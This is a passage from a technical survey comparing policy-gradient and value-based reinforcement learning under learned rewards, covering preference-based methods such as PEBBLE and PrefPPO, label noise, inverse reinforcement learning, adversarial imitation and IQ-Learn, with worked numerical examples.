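Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The data impose a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the agent has no data on the rest. At best it picks the top response among those it has data on, and the highest of n normal draws grows only as √(2 log n). Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy cannot raise the limit and leaves more room for exploiting errors.

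Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and learned reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gain was nearly linear in √(log M), which increases by only 40% when M rises from 600 to 300,000. A line in log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, but lines in √M and M fitted much worse. The pattern also held when a third of the labels were wrong, although the fit was usually slightly looser.

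None of these tests involved training a policy. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates π₀(a) exp(r(a)/τ), the policy that soft Q-learning and KL-regularised policy gradients share. The limit on the gain should therefore hold for both families if they reach that policy, but the tests cannot show which family would reach it with less damage during training.

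## Comparisons on control tasks with rewards learned from preferences

The most direct comparisons of the two families under a learned reward use simulated robots. On the main benchmark, the SAC-based method PEBBLE usually outperforms the PPO-based method PrefPPO. PrefPPO often loses a smaller share of its score when the teacher gives wrong answers. However, wrong answers lower both methods' scores about as much as halving the number of labels does, so these results are weak evidence that either family handles reward noise better.

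### A reward that changes during training

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for this work with a loop of three processes that run at the same time. The agent acts and learns to maximise the reward predicted by a neural network. People compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour. The reward network trains on all the comparisons so far, using the Bradley-Terry model. Agents learned Atari games and simulated robot tasks with feedback on less than 1% of their experience.

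Collecting comparisons throughout training helps correct exploitable errors in the reward network. When an agent exploits an error, the behaviour appears in its clips, and people can then judge those clips worse than others. However, this also means that the same behaviour earns different rewards at different times.

Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods because they wanted algorithms that could cope with a changing reward. They used A2C for Atari and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, for the robots. Both are on-policy, so each update uses fresh experience scored by a recent version of the reward network. When the reward changes, a policy that has settled on one behaviour may still explore too little to find another that now scores better, so they adjusted TRPO's bonus for random behaviour. This was the only setting they changed from its usual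 value. They did not base their choice of policy gradients on a comparison with value-based methods.

They also allowed for careless answers by assuming that a person responds at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability that a person prefers a given clip between 5% and 95%. Suppose the network predicts a reward 6 higher for one clip and the person picks the other. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, the loss is 6.0 and keeps growing as the difference in predicted reward grows. Under the adjusted formula, the loss cannot exceed 3.0, so one careless answer distorts the reward less.

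### Relabelling stored experience

On-policy methods need more experience, so the people giving feedback may have to supervise for longer. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, used SAC instead, with past experience stored in a replay buffer. To keep the stored rewards up to date, PEBBLE works as follows:

1. The agent explores without a teacher, earning a reward for reaching states far from those already in the buffer. The buffer stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state.
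2. At regular intervals, the teacher compares a batch of clip pairs, and the reward network trains on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. The program goes through the entire buffer and replaces every stored reward with the updated network's output. The states and actions stay the same. The first time, this also removes the exploration rewards.
4. The agent collects new experience, which the same network scores.
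5. SAC draws random batches from the buffer to update its critic and policy. Training continues from step 4 until the next round of comparisons.

Without step 3, the critic would learn from several reward functions at once. It minimises the squared difference between Q(s,a) and r + γV(s′), so when stored rewards for the same action differ, it learns their average. For example, the buffer might hold ten copies of an action that leads back to the same state, eight with an old reward of 1 and two with the current reward of 0.2. The average is 0.84, so at γ = 0.99 the action's value converges to 84 instead of the 20 that the current reward would give. The policy may then keep choosing an action that the current reward network no longer rewards highly. New experience lowers the average only slowly. The buffer would need 56 copies with the new reward, alongside the eight old ones, to bring it down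 to 0.3.

Relabelling corrects the stored rewards immediately, but the critic takes longer to adjust because it bootstraps. If the critic had learned a value of 100 from the old reward, each exact update after relabelling would remove only 1% of the remaining error, and half would be left after 69 updates. PPO's critic also goes out of date, but with the settings Lee and colleagues chose in B-Pref, PPO's advantage estimates depend mainly on the rewards observed over roughly the next ten steps and use the critic for later rewards.

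Relabelling applies every reward-network update to all past experience, including updates that make the network worse. If an update introduces an exploitable error, SAC can learn from it without repeating the behaviour that the error rewards. PPO encounters the error only if its current policy still produces that behaviour. For the same reason, SAC can benefit sooner when an update fixes an error.

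One experiment separates the effect of a changing reward from the effect of a wrong one. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, froze the reward network that PEBBLE had learned and trained a new SAC agent on it from scratch. On a two-legged walking task, the new agent usually did slightly worse than the original agent, which had learned while the reward was changing. On a four-legged one, it did worse, equally well or better, depending on the number of labels. So with relabelling, a changing reward did not consistently hurt SAC. However, the frozen network may have been less accurate for the new agent because it had been trained on clips of the original agent's behaviour.

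### PEBBLE against PrefPPO

B-Pref compares the two methods on four tasks. A two-legged robot (Walker) and a four-legged robot (Quadruped) learn to walk, and a robot arm learns to press a button (Button Press) or sweep an object into a hole (Sweep Into). Six simulated teachers compare clips using the true reward. One answers perfectly, and the other five deviate from this in different ways.

| Teacher | How it compares two clips |
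|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Chooses at random, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula |
| Mistake | Prefers the worse clip one time in ten |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |
| Skip | Doesn't answer if neither clip is good enough |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if their rewards are close |

The stochastic teacher errs mainly when two clips have similar true rewards. If one clip's true reward is higher by 5, the teacher picks the wrong clip less than 1% of the time. The mistake teacher is equally likely to be wrong whether the difference is large or small.

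Lee and colleagues ran each combination ten times and averaged the middle half of the final scores. PEBBLE outperformed PrefPPO in most environments, by a wide margin on the robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well when the labels were correct but often poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. On Quadruped, the skip and equal teachers led to better results than the oracle. Training on softened labels (95% and 5% instead of 100% and 0%) helped PEBBLE only slightly with the mistake teacher.

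PEBBLE and PrefPPO both used pre-training and query selection, so these can't explain much of PEBBLE's lead, although PEBBLE's exploration phase lasted 10,000 steps and PrefPPO's lasted 32,000. PEBBLE's reuse of past experience is a more likely explanation. The settings also differed because Lee and colleagues tuned each method separately for each task. On the walking tasks, for example, PEBBLE's agent had two layers of 1,024 units and PrefPPO's had three layers of 256.

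The two agents also learned from different reward networks. Each teacher judged clips of the agent it was training, so an agent that explored well gave its teacher more informative clips and probably received a more accurate reward. PEBBLE's lead could come from a better reward, from better use of a given reward, or from both. Training PPO and SAC on one frozen reward network would help separate these explanations.

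### How the ranking changes with the number of labels

Metcalf and colleagues ran both methods ten times with each of several label budgets. They divided each agent's return by that of an agent trained on the true reward and averaged this ratio over training, so agents that learn faster score higher. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the scores for Cheetah, a task in which a two-legged robot learns to run.

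| Labels | PEBBLE, oracle | PrefPPO, oracle | PEBBLE, 10% mistakes | PrefPPO, 10% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.87 ± 0.18 | 0.71 ± 0.06 | 0.82 ± 0.18 | 0.72 ± 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.86 ± 0.14 | 0.62 ± 0.04 | 0.84 ± 0.18 | 0.63 ± 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.71 ± 0.23 | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.62 ± 0.22 | 0.73 ± 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.40 ± 0.14 | 0.46 ± 0.04 | 0.40 ± 0.13 | 0.51 ± 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.35 ± 0.11 | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 0.26 ± 0.10 | 0.49 ± 0.07 |

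With correct labels, PEBBLE scores higher than PrefPPO when there are at least 200 labels, and PrefPPO scores higher with 100 or 50. The gap at 50 labels is almost four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. PrefPPO also scores higher on Walker and Quadruped at every label count, while PEBBLE scores higher on both robot-arm tasks at every label count.

PrefPPO's leads may not mean that it behaved better. Metcalf and colleagues do not make clear whether they divided its return by that of PPO or of SAC. They call PrefPPO's performance poor, yet with 200 correct labels on Walker it scores 0.93 against PEBBLE's 0.52. This would make sense if they divided by PPO's return and PPO learned slowly even from the true reward. For example, if the average return was 100 for a barely trained agent, 200 for PPO with the true reward and 600 for SAC with the true reward, the barely trained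 agent would score 0.5 relative to PPO but 0.17 relative to SAC. A low baseline could also explain why PrefPPO scores so well with very few labels.

Pre-training may also have differed here, since Metcalf and colleagues describe an exploration phase only for PEBBLE and its variants.

### How much wrong labels cost each method

Methods are easier to compare by the percentage of their score that they lose when the teacher makes errors, because the choice of baseline largely cancels out. The following table gives the percentage loss relative to the oracle in each method's total score over all label budgets, calculated from Metcalf and colleagues' results. Negative numbers are gains.

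| Task | PEBBLE, 10% mistakes | PrefPPO, 10% mistakes | PEBBLE, stochastic teacher | PrefPPO, stochastic teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 11 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Cheetah | 8 | −8 | 13 | 0 |
| Quadruped | 20 | 3 | 23 | 0 |
| Button Press | 30 | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| Sweep Into | 31 | 1 | −28 | 57 |

With 10% of preference labels wrong, PrefPPO lost a smaller share of its score than PEBBLE on four of the five tasks. The clearest case is Quadruped with 1,000 labels, where PEBBLE fell from 0.86 to 0.53 and PrefPPO from 0.90 to 0.88. The difference between those proportional losses is about three standard errors, but this is one of 24 combinations of task and label budget.

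Results with the stochastic teacher are less consistent. PrefPPO again lost less than PEBBLE on Cheetah and Quadruped, but on Sweep Into it lost more than half its score while PEBBLE improved. Wrong labels should not normally help, so gains of this size suggest the estimates are unreliable. PrefPPO's scores also had little room to fall on the robot-arm tasks, where they never exceeded 0.19 with the oracle or the mistake teacher.

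Labeling mistakes may lower scores mostly because they reduce the information in the labels. In information theory, a yes-or-no answer that is wrong 10% of the time carries about 53% as much information as a reliable one, so 1,000 such labels should carry roughly as much as 530 correct ones. On Walker, PEBBLE scored 0.76 with 1,000 labels, 10% of them wrong, and 0.74 with 500 correct labels. Across the 16 combinations of task and budget for which Metcalf and colleagues also tested half the budget, PEBBLE averaged 0.01 higher with 10% mistakes than with half as many correct labels, and PrefPPO averaged 0.05 higher. Individual results varied much more. For example, PEBBLE scored 0.55 on Quadruped with 2,000 labels, 10% of them wrong, and 0.86 with 1,000 correct ones.

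This pattern suggests that most of the damage happens while the reward network is learning from the labels. If so, how much a method loses depends largely on how much it benefits from more labels, which is different from how well it tolerates errors in the reward. PrefPPO's slightly better average may reflect a real advantage, but the uncertain baseline and the variation between results make it hard to tell.

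A method can lose a larger share of its score to label errors and still score higher than its rival. Metcalf and colleagues' own method, REED, trains part of the reward network to predict the next state, so the network can learn from all of the agent's experience, not only the labelled clips. With 500 correct labels on Quadruped, adding one version of REED raised PEBBLE's score from 0.56 to 1.1. With 10% of the labels wrong, that version lost 42% of its score and ordinary PEBBLE lost 14%, but REED still scored higher, at 0.64 against 0.48.

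### Which comparisons the teacher gets wrong

Real teachers probably make more mistakes on some pairs of clips than on others. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, call this feature-dependent noise, because the chance of a wrong label depends on what the clips contain. They tested PEBBLE and three related methods with 10% to 40% of the labels wrong, on three walking or running tasks and three robot-arm tasks. All four methods train SAC agents, so the study shows how the type of label error affects SAC, but not whether it would affect PPO differently.

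Li and colleagues first flipped labels with the same probability for all clips. PEBBLE's final return on Walker fell from 864 with 10% of labels wrong to 127 with 40% wrong. A label that is wrong 40% of the time is still right more often than not, but it carries only about 3% as much information as a reliable one, so the 1,000 labels in this test were equivalent to about 30 correct ones.

They then concentrated the same number of errors on particular pairs. One version targeted pairs of similar clips, and another targeted pairs whose ranking was most uncertain under the reward network. A mixed version combined that uncertainty with differences in the robot's joint forces or in how far its arm moved. Each column of the table gives the number of combinations of task and noise level, out of 12, in which PEBBLE's average return was lower than under uniform flips.

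| Pairs with wrong labels | Walking and running | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Similar clips | 7 | 2 |
| Pairs the network is least sure about | 6 | 5 |
| Mixed version | 11 | 3 |

If the choice of pairs made no difference, each count would be about 6. The mixed version was clearly more harmful than uniform flips on the walking and running tasks, but usually less harmful on the robot-arm tasks. Li and colleagues chose the mixture's weights for the walking and running tasks after trying several, which made a harmful version easier to find. Each average comes from only five runs. RIME, a variant of PEBBLE designed to filter out wrong labels, was often not the best of the four methods under this kind of noise.

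Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can replace the human teacher. Li and colleagues asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL to compare images from CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, gave the wrong answer 45.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The agent trained on its labels nevertheless reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the researchers flipped the same share of labels uniformly.

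Most of the model's errors involved nearly identical images, which explains how the agent could still learn. If 90% of pairs look alike, a teacher that guesses on those and is always right about the rest has an error rate of 45%. Randomly flipping 45% of all labels produces the same error rate but makes the clear cases almost as uninformative as the close ones. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a teacher's mistakes will do.

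The larger models do not show the same advantage over uniform flips. The 32-billion-parameter model was wrong only 7% of the time, but its agent reached −158, while the agent trained with uniform flips at that rate reached −22. Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once each, so this reversal could be due to chance.

On a harder task, in which a robot arm moves a football into a goal, the three models were wrong 30% to 46% of the time and none of the agents learned the task. In one comparison, the ball was already in the goal, but the model classified it as out of view and chose the other image. If a model makes this mistake whenever the goal hides the ball, its labels will keep penalising successful behaviour, and collecting more of them will not help.

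## Inferring the reward from demonstrations

Some behaviour is easier to demonstrate than to score or compare. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that an expert's demonstrated behaviour would maximise. An agent can then learn from that reward with a policy-gradient or value-based algorithm. The inferred reward can contain the same kinds of error as a preference model, and even unlimited, perfect demonstrations do not determine it uniquely.

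Behavioural cloning avoids the problem by training a network to predict the expert's action in each state, without using a reward. Small prediction errors then take the agent into states the expert never visited, where its predictions are worse. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the task's length. A learned reward can guide the agent back because it also scores behaviour missing from the demonstrations, although those scores are based on the least data.

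### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) call the central difficulty degeneracy, meaning that many different reward functions each make the observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because it makes every behaviour optimal.

Potential-based shaping generates many less obvious members. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

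r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 0.9, a potential Φ of 10 in a doorway and 0 elsewhere adds 9 to the agent's reward for entering the doorway and subtracts 10 for leaving. The subtraction comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 9 and the two cancel. Over an endless run, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this holds in every environment. Apart from rescaling, any other change to the reward can alter the best policy in some environment.

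Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the whole set for an expert who maximises reward plus λ times the policy's entropy. Every reward that produces the policy π has the form

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where v can be any function of the state. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The remaining n numbers are the values of v, which the demonstrations leave open. The last two terms are a shaping term with potential −v, averaged over next states, so for this kind of expert shaping is the only ambiguity.

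Every reward in the set leads to the expert's policy in the original environment, so the ambiguity matters only when the environment changes. Suppose a driver nearly always turns left to reach a bridge. Setting v to zero gives the reward λ log π, which is still higher for turning left after the bridge has closed. A reward for reaching the destination would lead the agent to take another route. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward can be determined up to a constant by observing two experts who share it but face sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors.

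### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Real experts also make mistakes, so a method that assumes perfect behaviour may find no sensible reward that fits. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume instead that better paths are more likely:

P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

R(path) is the total reward along the path, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with all possible paths in place of two clips. The total reward is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. Many distributions over paths match the average features of the demonstrations. The formula gives the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages.

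Training adjusts each weight by the difference between the feature's average in the demonstrations and its average under the model. Suppose drivers choose between a motorway and a local road, and 80% take the motorway. A model with a weight of zero on the motorway predicts 50%, so training raises the weight until the model predicts 80%, which happens at log 4, or about 1.39.

Random slips weaken the learned preference but don't change its direction. If a driver always means to take the motorway but slips one time in ten, the learned weight on the motorway settles at log 9, or 2.2, whereas with no slips it would grow without limit. A mistake the driver makes consistently looks exactly like a preference. As with wrong preference labels, both kinds of mistake leave a repeatable error in the learned reward.

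Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on about 13,000 trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips held out from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. A model that chose each turn according to the value of the best route beyond it reached 77.3%.

A model in which the demonstrator chooses each action according to its best achievable value can give equally good routes different probabilities, a flaw that matters for value-based methods. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the destination, and two of them begin with the same turn. The two possible first turns have the same best value, so the model gives each a probability of one half, and the two routes that share a turn get a quarter each. The maximum-entropy model gives every route a third. A value function can reproduce these equal probabilities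 if it replaces the maximum with log Σ exp, which raises the value of the shared turn by log 2. This is the soft value function used in soft Q-learning.

The formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that weights an action by its average exponentiated reward, which favours gambles. If an expert must choose between a guaranteed reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2, the approximation predicts the gamble 61% of the time. Fitting it to an expert who is indifferent between the two would therefore lead to the false conclusion that the expert dislikes gambling.

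### A discriminator as the reward

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, replaces hand-written features with a discriminator. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts with its current policy.
2. The discriminator trains on state-action pairs from the expert and the agent. Its output D(s,a) is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert.
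3. A policy-gradient method, originally TRPO, updates the policy to maximise the reward −ln(1 − D).

With equal amounts of data from both sides, an ideal discriminator's output D for a state-action pair is the expert's frequency for that pair divided by the sum of the expert's and the agent's. If a pair is three times as common in the expert's data, D is 0.75 and the reward is 1.39. Once the agent matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere and the reward no longer distinguishes good actions from bad ones. A GAIL reward therefore measures the gap between the expert and the current policy rather than providing a lasting description of the task.

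Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), by Fu, Luo and Levine, aims for a reward that can be reused. It pays ln D − ln(1 − D), which for an ideal discriminator is the logarithm of the expert's frequency divided by the agent's. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, give the form of its discriminator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), with f = g(s,a,s′) + γh(s′) − h(s)

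The networks g and h are trained together. The h terms shape the reward, so they can absorb the part of it that the demonstrations leave open, and g can represent a reward that transfers to other environments. When the agent matches the expert and D is 0.5, f equals log π, so the discriminator still contains information about the behaviour.

Both methods are subject to error. The demonstrations are a small sample, and the discriminator may distinguish them from the policy's behaviour by irrelevant details. The discriminator also lags behind the policy. Estimating the policy gradient from a limited number of runs adds more error. Retraining the discriminator can correct errors the policy could exploit, as new comparisons do in Christiano and colleagues' loop, but without further human judgements.

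### Rewards that depend on the length of the episode

The formula that converts the discriminator's output D into a reward can shape the policy's behaviour even when the discriminator has learned nothing. The table gives the discounted return at γ = 0.99 when D is 0.5 for every state and action.

| Reward | Each step | Episode of 10 steps | Episode of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 0.693 | 6.6 | 69.3 |
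| ln D | −0.693 | −6.6 | −69.3 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded with −ln(1 − D) learns to keep the episode going, and one rewarded with ln D learns to end it. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested the first reward, with D fixed at 0.5, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. The agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and outperformed behavioural cloning without having seen any demonstrations. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator learned anything useful.

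The bias persists with a trained discriminator. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. Moving from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The step back gets no reward because the expert never takes it. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour.

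The AIRL reward can have either sign, but it is also biased early in training, when the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrations. If D is 0.1, each step gives a reward of −2.2, so an agent that can end the episode by falling over may learn to do so immediately.

These biases arise because the algorithms implicitly assign zero reward after an episode ends. In an endless task, adding a constant to every reward is a form of shaping and does not change the optimal policy. If rewards stop when an episode ends, the same constant can give the agent an incentive to prolong the episode or cut it short.

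Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy adds an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end of an episode and never leaves. An extra number in the state description marks it. The program adds absorbing states to the expert's episodes as well as the agent's, so the discriminator learns a reward for them too. The return from the last real step becomes

r(last step) + γ r(absorbing state) / (1 − γ)

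When the discriminator's output D is 0.5 everywhere, including the absorbing state, every episode now has a return of 69.3, regardless of its length. If the agent falls but the expert never does, absorbing states appear only in the agent's data. D then moves towards 0 for those states, so the agent earns almost no reward after a fall. If the expert finishes quickly, the discriminator learns to reward finishing.

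On two tasks with a simulated robot arm, GAIL's reward without this correction failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, while Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which includes the correction, learned quickly. This bias is a repeatable error that does not depend on the learning algorithm, so replacing the policy-gradient learner with a value-based one would not remove it.

### An off-policy learner for the same reward

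Discriminator-Actor-Critic also replaces the on-policy learner with TD3. GAIL could learn from as few as 200 expert transitions, but it needed up to 25 million steps of the agent's own experience with TRPO, or about 10 million with PPO. Discriminator-Actor-Critic needed about a tenth as much on average. Like PEBBLE, it relabels stored experience, using the latest discriminator whenever TD3 draws a transition from the replay buffer.

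The discriminator also trains on the buffer, which adds an error because the buffer contains the behaviour of every earlier policy as well as the current one. Suppose the expert and the current policy both choose an action half the time, but that action makes up only a tenth of the buffer. The correct D is 0.5, which gives an AIRL reward of 0, but a discriminator trained on the buffer outputs 0.83, which gives a reward of 1.61. The agent then gets a positive reward for an action it already takes as often as the expert does. Weighting the stored samples by how likely the current policy is to produce them would correct this, but the weights are hard to estimate and can be erratic. Kostrikov and colleagues left them out and found that the method still worked well.

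Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)*, object that training on old samples changes the objective, so the agent is not guaranteed to recover the expert's behaviour. They add that a changing reward can make actor-critic methods converge slowly or diverge. Their method trains the discriminator before the agent starts learning, then uses it to sort each new transition into one of two buffers, with a fixed reward of 1 or 0. The reward no longer changes during training, but the discriminator never learns from the ways the agent exploits the reward.

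Orsini and colleagues' results suggest that old samples do less damage in practice than in theory. Their discriminators worked best when the agent's examples came from the largest possible buffer. A larger buffer gives the discriminator more varied examples, which may outweigh the mismatch between old samples and the current policy.

### PPO against SAC, TD3 and D4PG

Orsini and colleagues ran the largest comparison of learning algorithms under a discriminator reward. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, five with walking or running robots and five with a robot hand. The algorithms were PPO and three off-policy actor-critic methods: SAC, TD3 and D4PG, a relative of TD3 whose critic predicts the distribution of returns. They used 11 demonstrations per task and kept only every twentieth step of each.

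To compare the learners, the researchers drew 57 settings at random for each of more than 120,000 agents and took the 95th percentile of each algorithm's scores. This is roughly the score an engineer could expect from the best of 13 random configurations. PPO needed far more experience than the other three algorithms, which performed about equally well.

This design is fairer than a comparison in which researchers tune one method more carefully than another. But each agent's score was its average true return over ten evaluations during training, so an agent that learned quickly beat one that reached the same level later. PPO discards its data after each update, which puts it at a disadvantage on this measure however well it handles reward errors. The study also did not control the discriminator's errors, and each agent learned from a different reward, as in the comparison of PEBBLE with PrefPPO.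 The result supports off-policy methods when experience is hard to collect, but it does not show that they tolerate a wrong reward better.

The study included a fourth reward, −h exp(h), where h is the AIRL reward. It did much worse than the others, mostly because it performed poorly with the off-policy learners. At h = 5 its value is −742, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that such extreme values caused the failure. Limiting the size of the rewards helped this formula considerably but made little difference to the others. A critic trained on bootstrapped targets would carry an extreme reward back to earlier states, which could explain why the off-policy learners were affected more, though the experiment did not test this.

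The rest of the training setup often mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Normalising the observations, for example, could improve or harm performance by more than changing the algorithm did. Starting from a policy trained by behavioural cloning brought little benefit, because the untrained critic and the untrained discriminator, which supplies the learned reward, quickly made the policy worse.

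The study also confirmed the bias towards long episodes. Without absorbing states, −ln(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards on the five tasks where episodes could end early and longer episodes usually meant better behaviour. This advantage disappeared when absorbing states were added.

### Human demonstrations

Most imitation experiments use demonstrations from a trained agent, which behaves more consistently than a person. Orsini and colleagues compared agent and human demonstrations on two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. With human demonstrations, the discriminator needed more regularisation (measures against overfitting), a smaller network and a lower learning rate, and it worked better without the actions as input.

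The best reward also changed, from AIRL's with synthetic demonstrations to GAIL's, −ln(1 − D), with human ones. The two formulas give very different rewards for behaviour that the expert never shows. At D = 0.001, the AIRL reward is −6.9 and the GAIL reward is 0.001. As D approaches 0, the AIRL penalty grows without limit, while the GAIL reward stays near 0.

An agent cannot always avoid behaving differently from the demonstrations. In these tasks, people could stop when they thought they had finished, but the agent always had to act for exactly 200 steps. People also paused to think, and some of the hammering demonstrations were probably failures. A severe penalty for every difference would push the agent to try to copy details that it cannot reproduce or that do not matter. Orsini and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and two tasks are too few to establish a general rule.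 The results still weaken any ranking of algorithms based only on synthetic demonstrations, including most of their own comparison of PPO with the off-policy methods.

### Reading the reward off a Q-function

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, dispense with the discriminator. Their method learns only a soft Q-function, which determines both the policy and the reward. Ordinary soft Q-learning starts with a reward and finds Q. Rearranging its consistency condition gives the reward instead:

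r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)], with V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

If Q(s,a) is 2, γ is 0.9 and the two actions in the next state have Q-values of 1 and 0, then V(s′) is 1.31 and the reward, Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)], is 0.82. The policy is π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), so Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s). The reward is therefore log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)], which is Cao and colleagues' formula with V in place of the free function v.

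Training maximises

E[r − r²/(4α)] over the expert's data − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

Here α is a constant. The first part raises the reward for the expert's actions, and the squared term keeps that reward from growing too large. The last part lowers the value the agent could reach from the starting states, so the method cannot satisfy the objective by assigning a high value to every action. With a fixed set of actions, the policy follows directly from Q without separate training. If actions are continuous, SAC trains a policy to approximate the one given by Q.

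The two designs are therefore vulnerable to different errors.

| Source of error | Discriminator and separate learner | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|
| Few demonstrations | Discriminator fits irrelevant details | Q-function fits irrelevant details |
| Reward and critic out of step | Possible, because the critic must keep up with a changing reward | None, because Q defines the reward |
| Policy not optimal for the current reward | Likely | Only with continuous actions |
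| Wrong action values | Distort the policy | Distort the policy and the reward |
| Change in the environment's dynamics | AIRL tries to separate out a transferable part | Recovered reward may no longer apply |

Errors in the action values matter more here because the reward is a small difference between large numbers. Suppose the true reward is 1 at every step and γ is 0.99, so both Q(s,a) and V(s′) should be 100. If both are 1% too high, the recovered reward is 101 − 0.99 × 101 = 1.01, which is almost correct. If Q(s,a) is 1% too high and V(s′) is 1% too low, the recovered reward is 101 − 0.99 × 99 = 2.99, almost three times the true value. Random errors in the next state's action values also tend to raise V(s′), for the same reason that they cause maximisation bias. Because V(s′) is subtracted, these errors tend to make the recovered reward too low.

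Garg and colleagues compared the methods on five robot tasks, giving each a single demonstration and training until the results stopped changing. The table gives the final returns.

| Task | GAIL | Discriminator-Actor-Critic | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
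| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

Discriminator-Actor-Critic and IQ-Learn both reuse stored experience, but IQ-Learn performs much better on Ant and Humanoid, so data reuse alone cannot explain its lead. The lead may come from how IQ-Learn represents the reward, but it may also come from tuning, since adversarial methods are very sensitive to it.

On Hopper, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. This is encouraging, but adding the same constant to every step's reward does not change the correlation, so the recovered rewards could still be biased towards long or short episodes.

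### Errors that IQ-Learn adds

IQ-Learn also has an episode-length problem, because it sets the value of terminal states to zero. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) show the consequence in *LS-IQ* by rewriting the objective of Garg and colleagues' practical version, which applies the squared penalty to the agent's data as well as the expert's. They show that applying the penalty this way amounts to training Q on fixed rewards, for example +1 for the expert's steps and −1 for the agent's.

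At γ = 0.99, an agent that keeps behaving unlike the expert then has an expected return of −100. If it falls and the episode ends, it receives only −1, so falling gives a far higher return than continuing. LS-IQ instead gives the terminal state the value r/(1 − γ). Since r is −1 for the agent, the return from falling is also −100. In a toy task where the agent had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area, it reached the target consistently with the corrected rule but not with the original.

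The scale of the action values is another problem. On a repetitive task such as walking, demonstrations may contain no terminal state. Each value then depends only on the next one, and nothing fixes their overall level. An endless series of +1 rewards is worth 100 after discounting, so LS-IQ trains the values of the expert's actions directly towards 100. It also clips the targets to the range from −100 to 100, so that one bad estimate cannot grow through bootstrapping. The direct targets improved performance significantly, though Al-Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that these targets bias the values towards the expert's data and that the justification for them is only intuitive.

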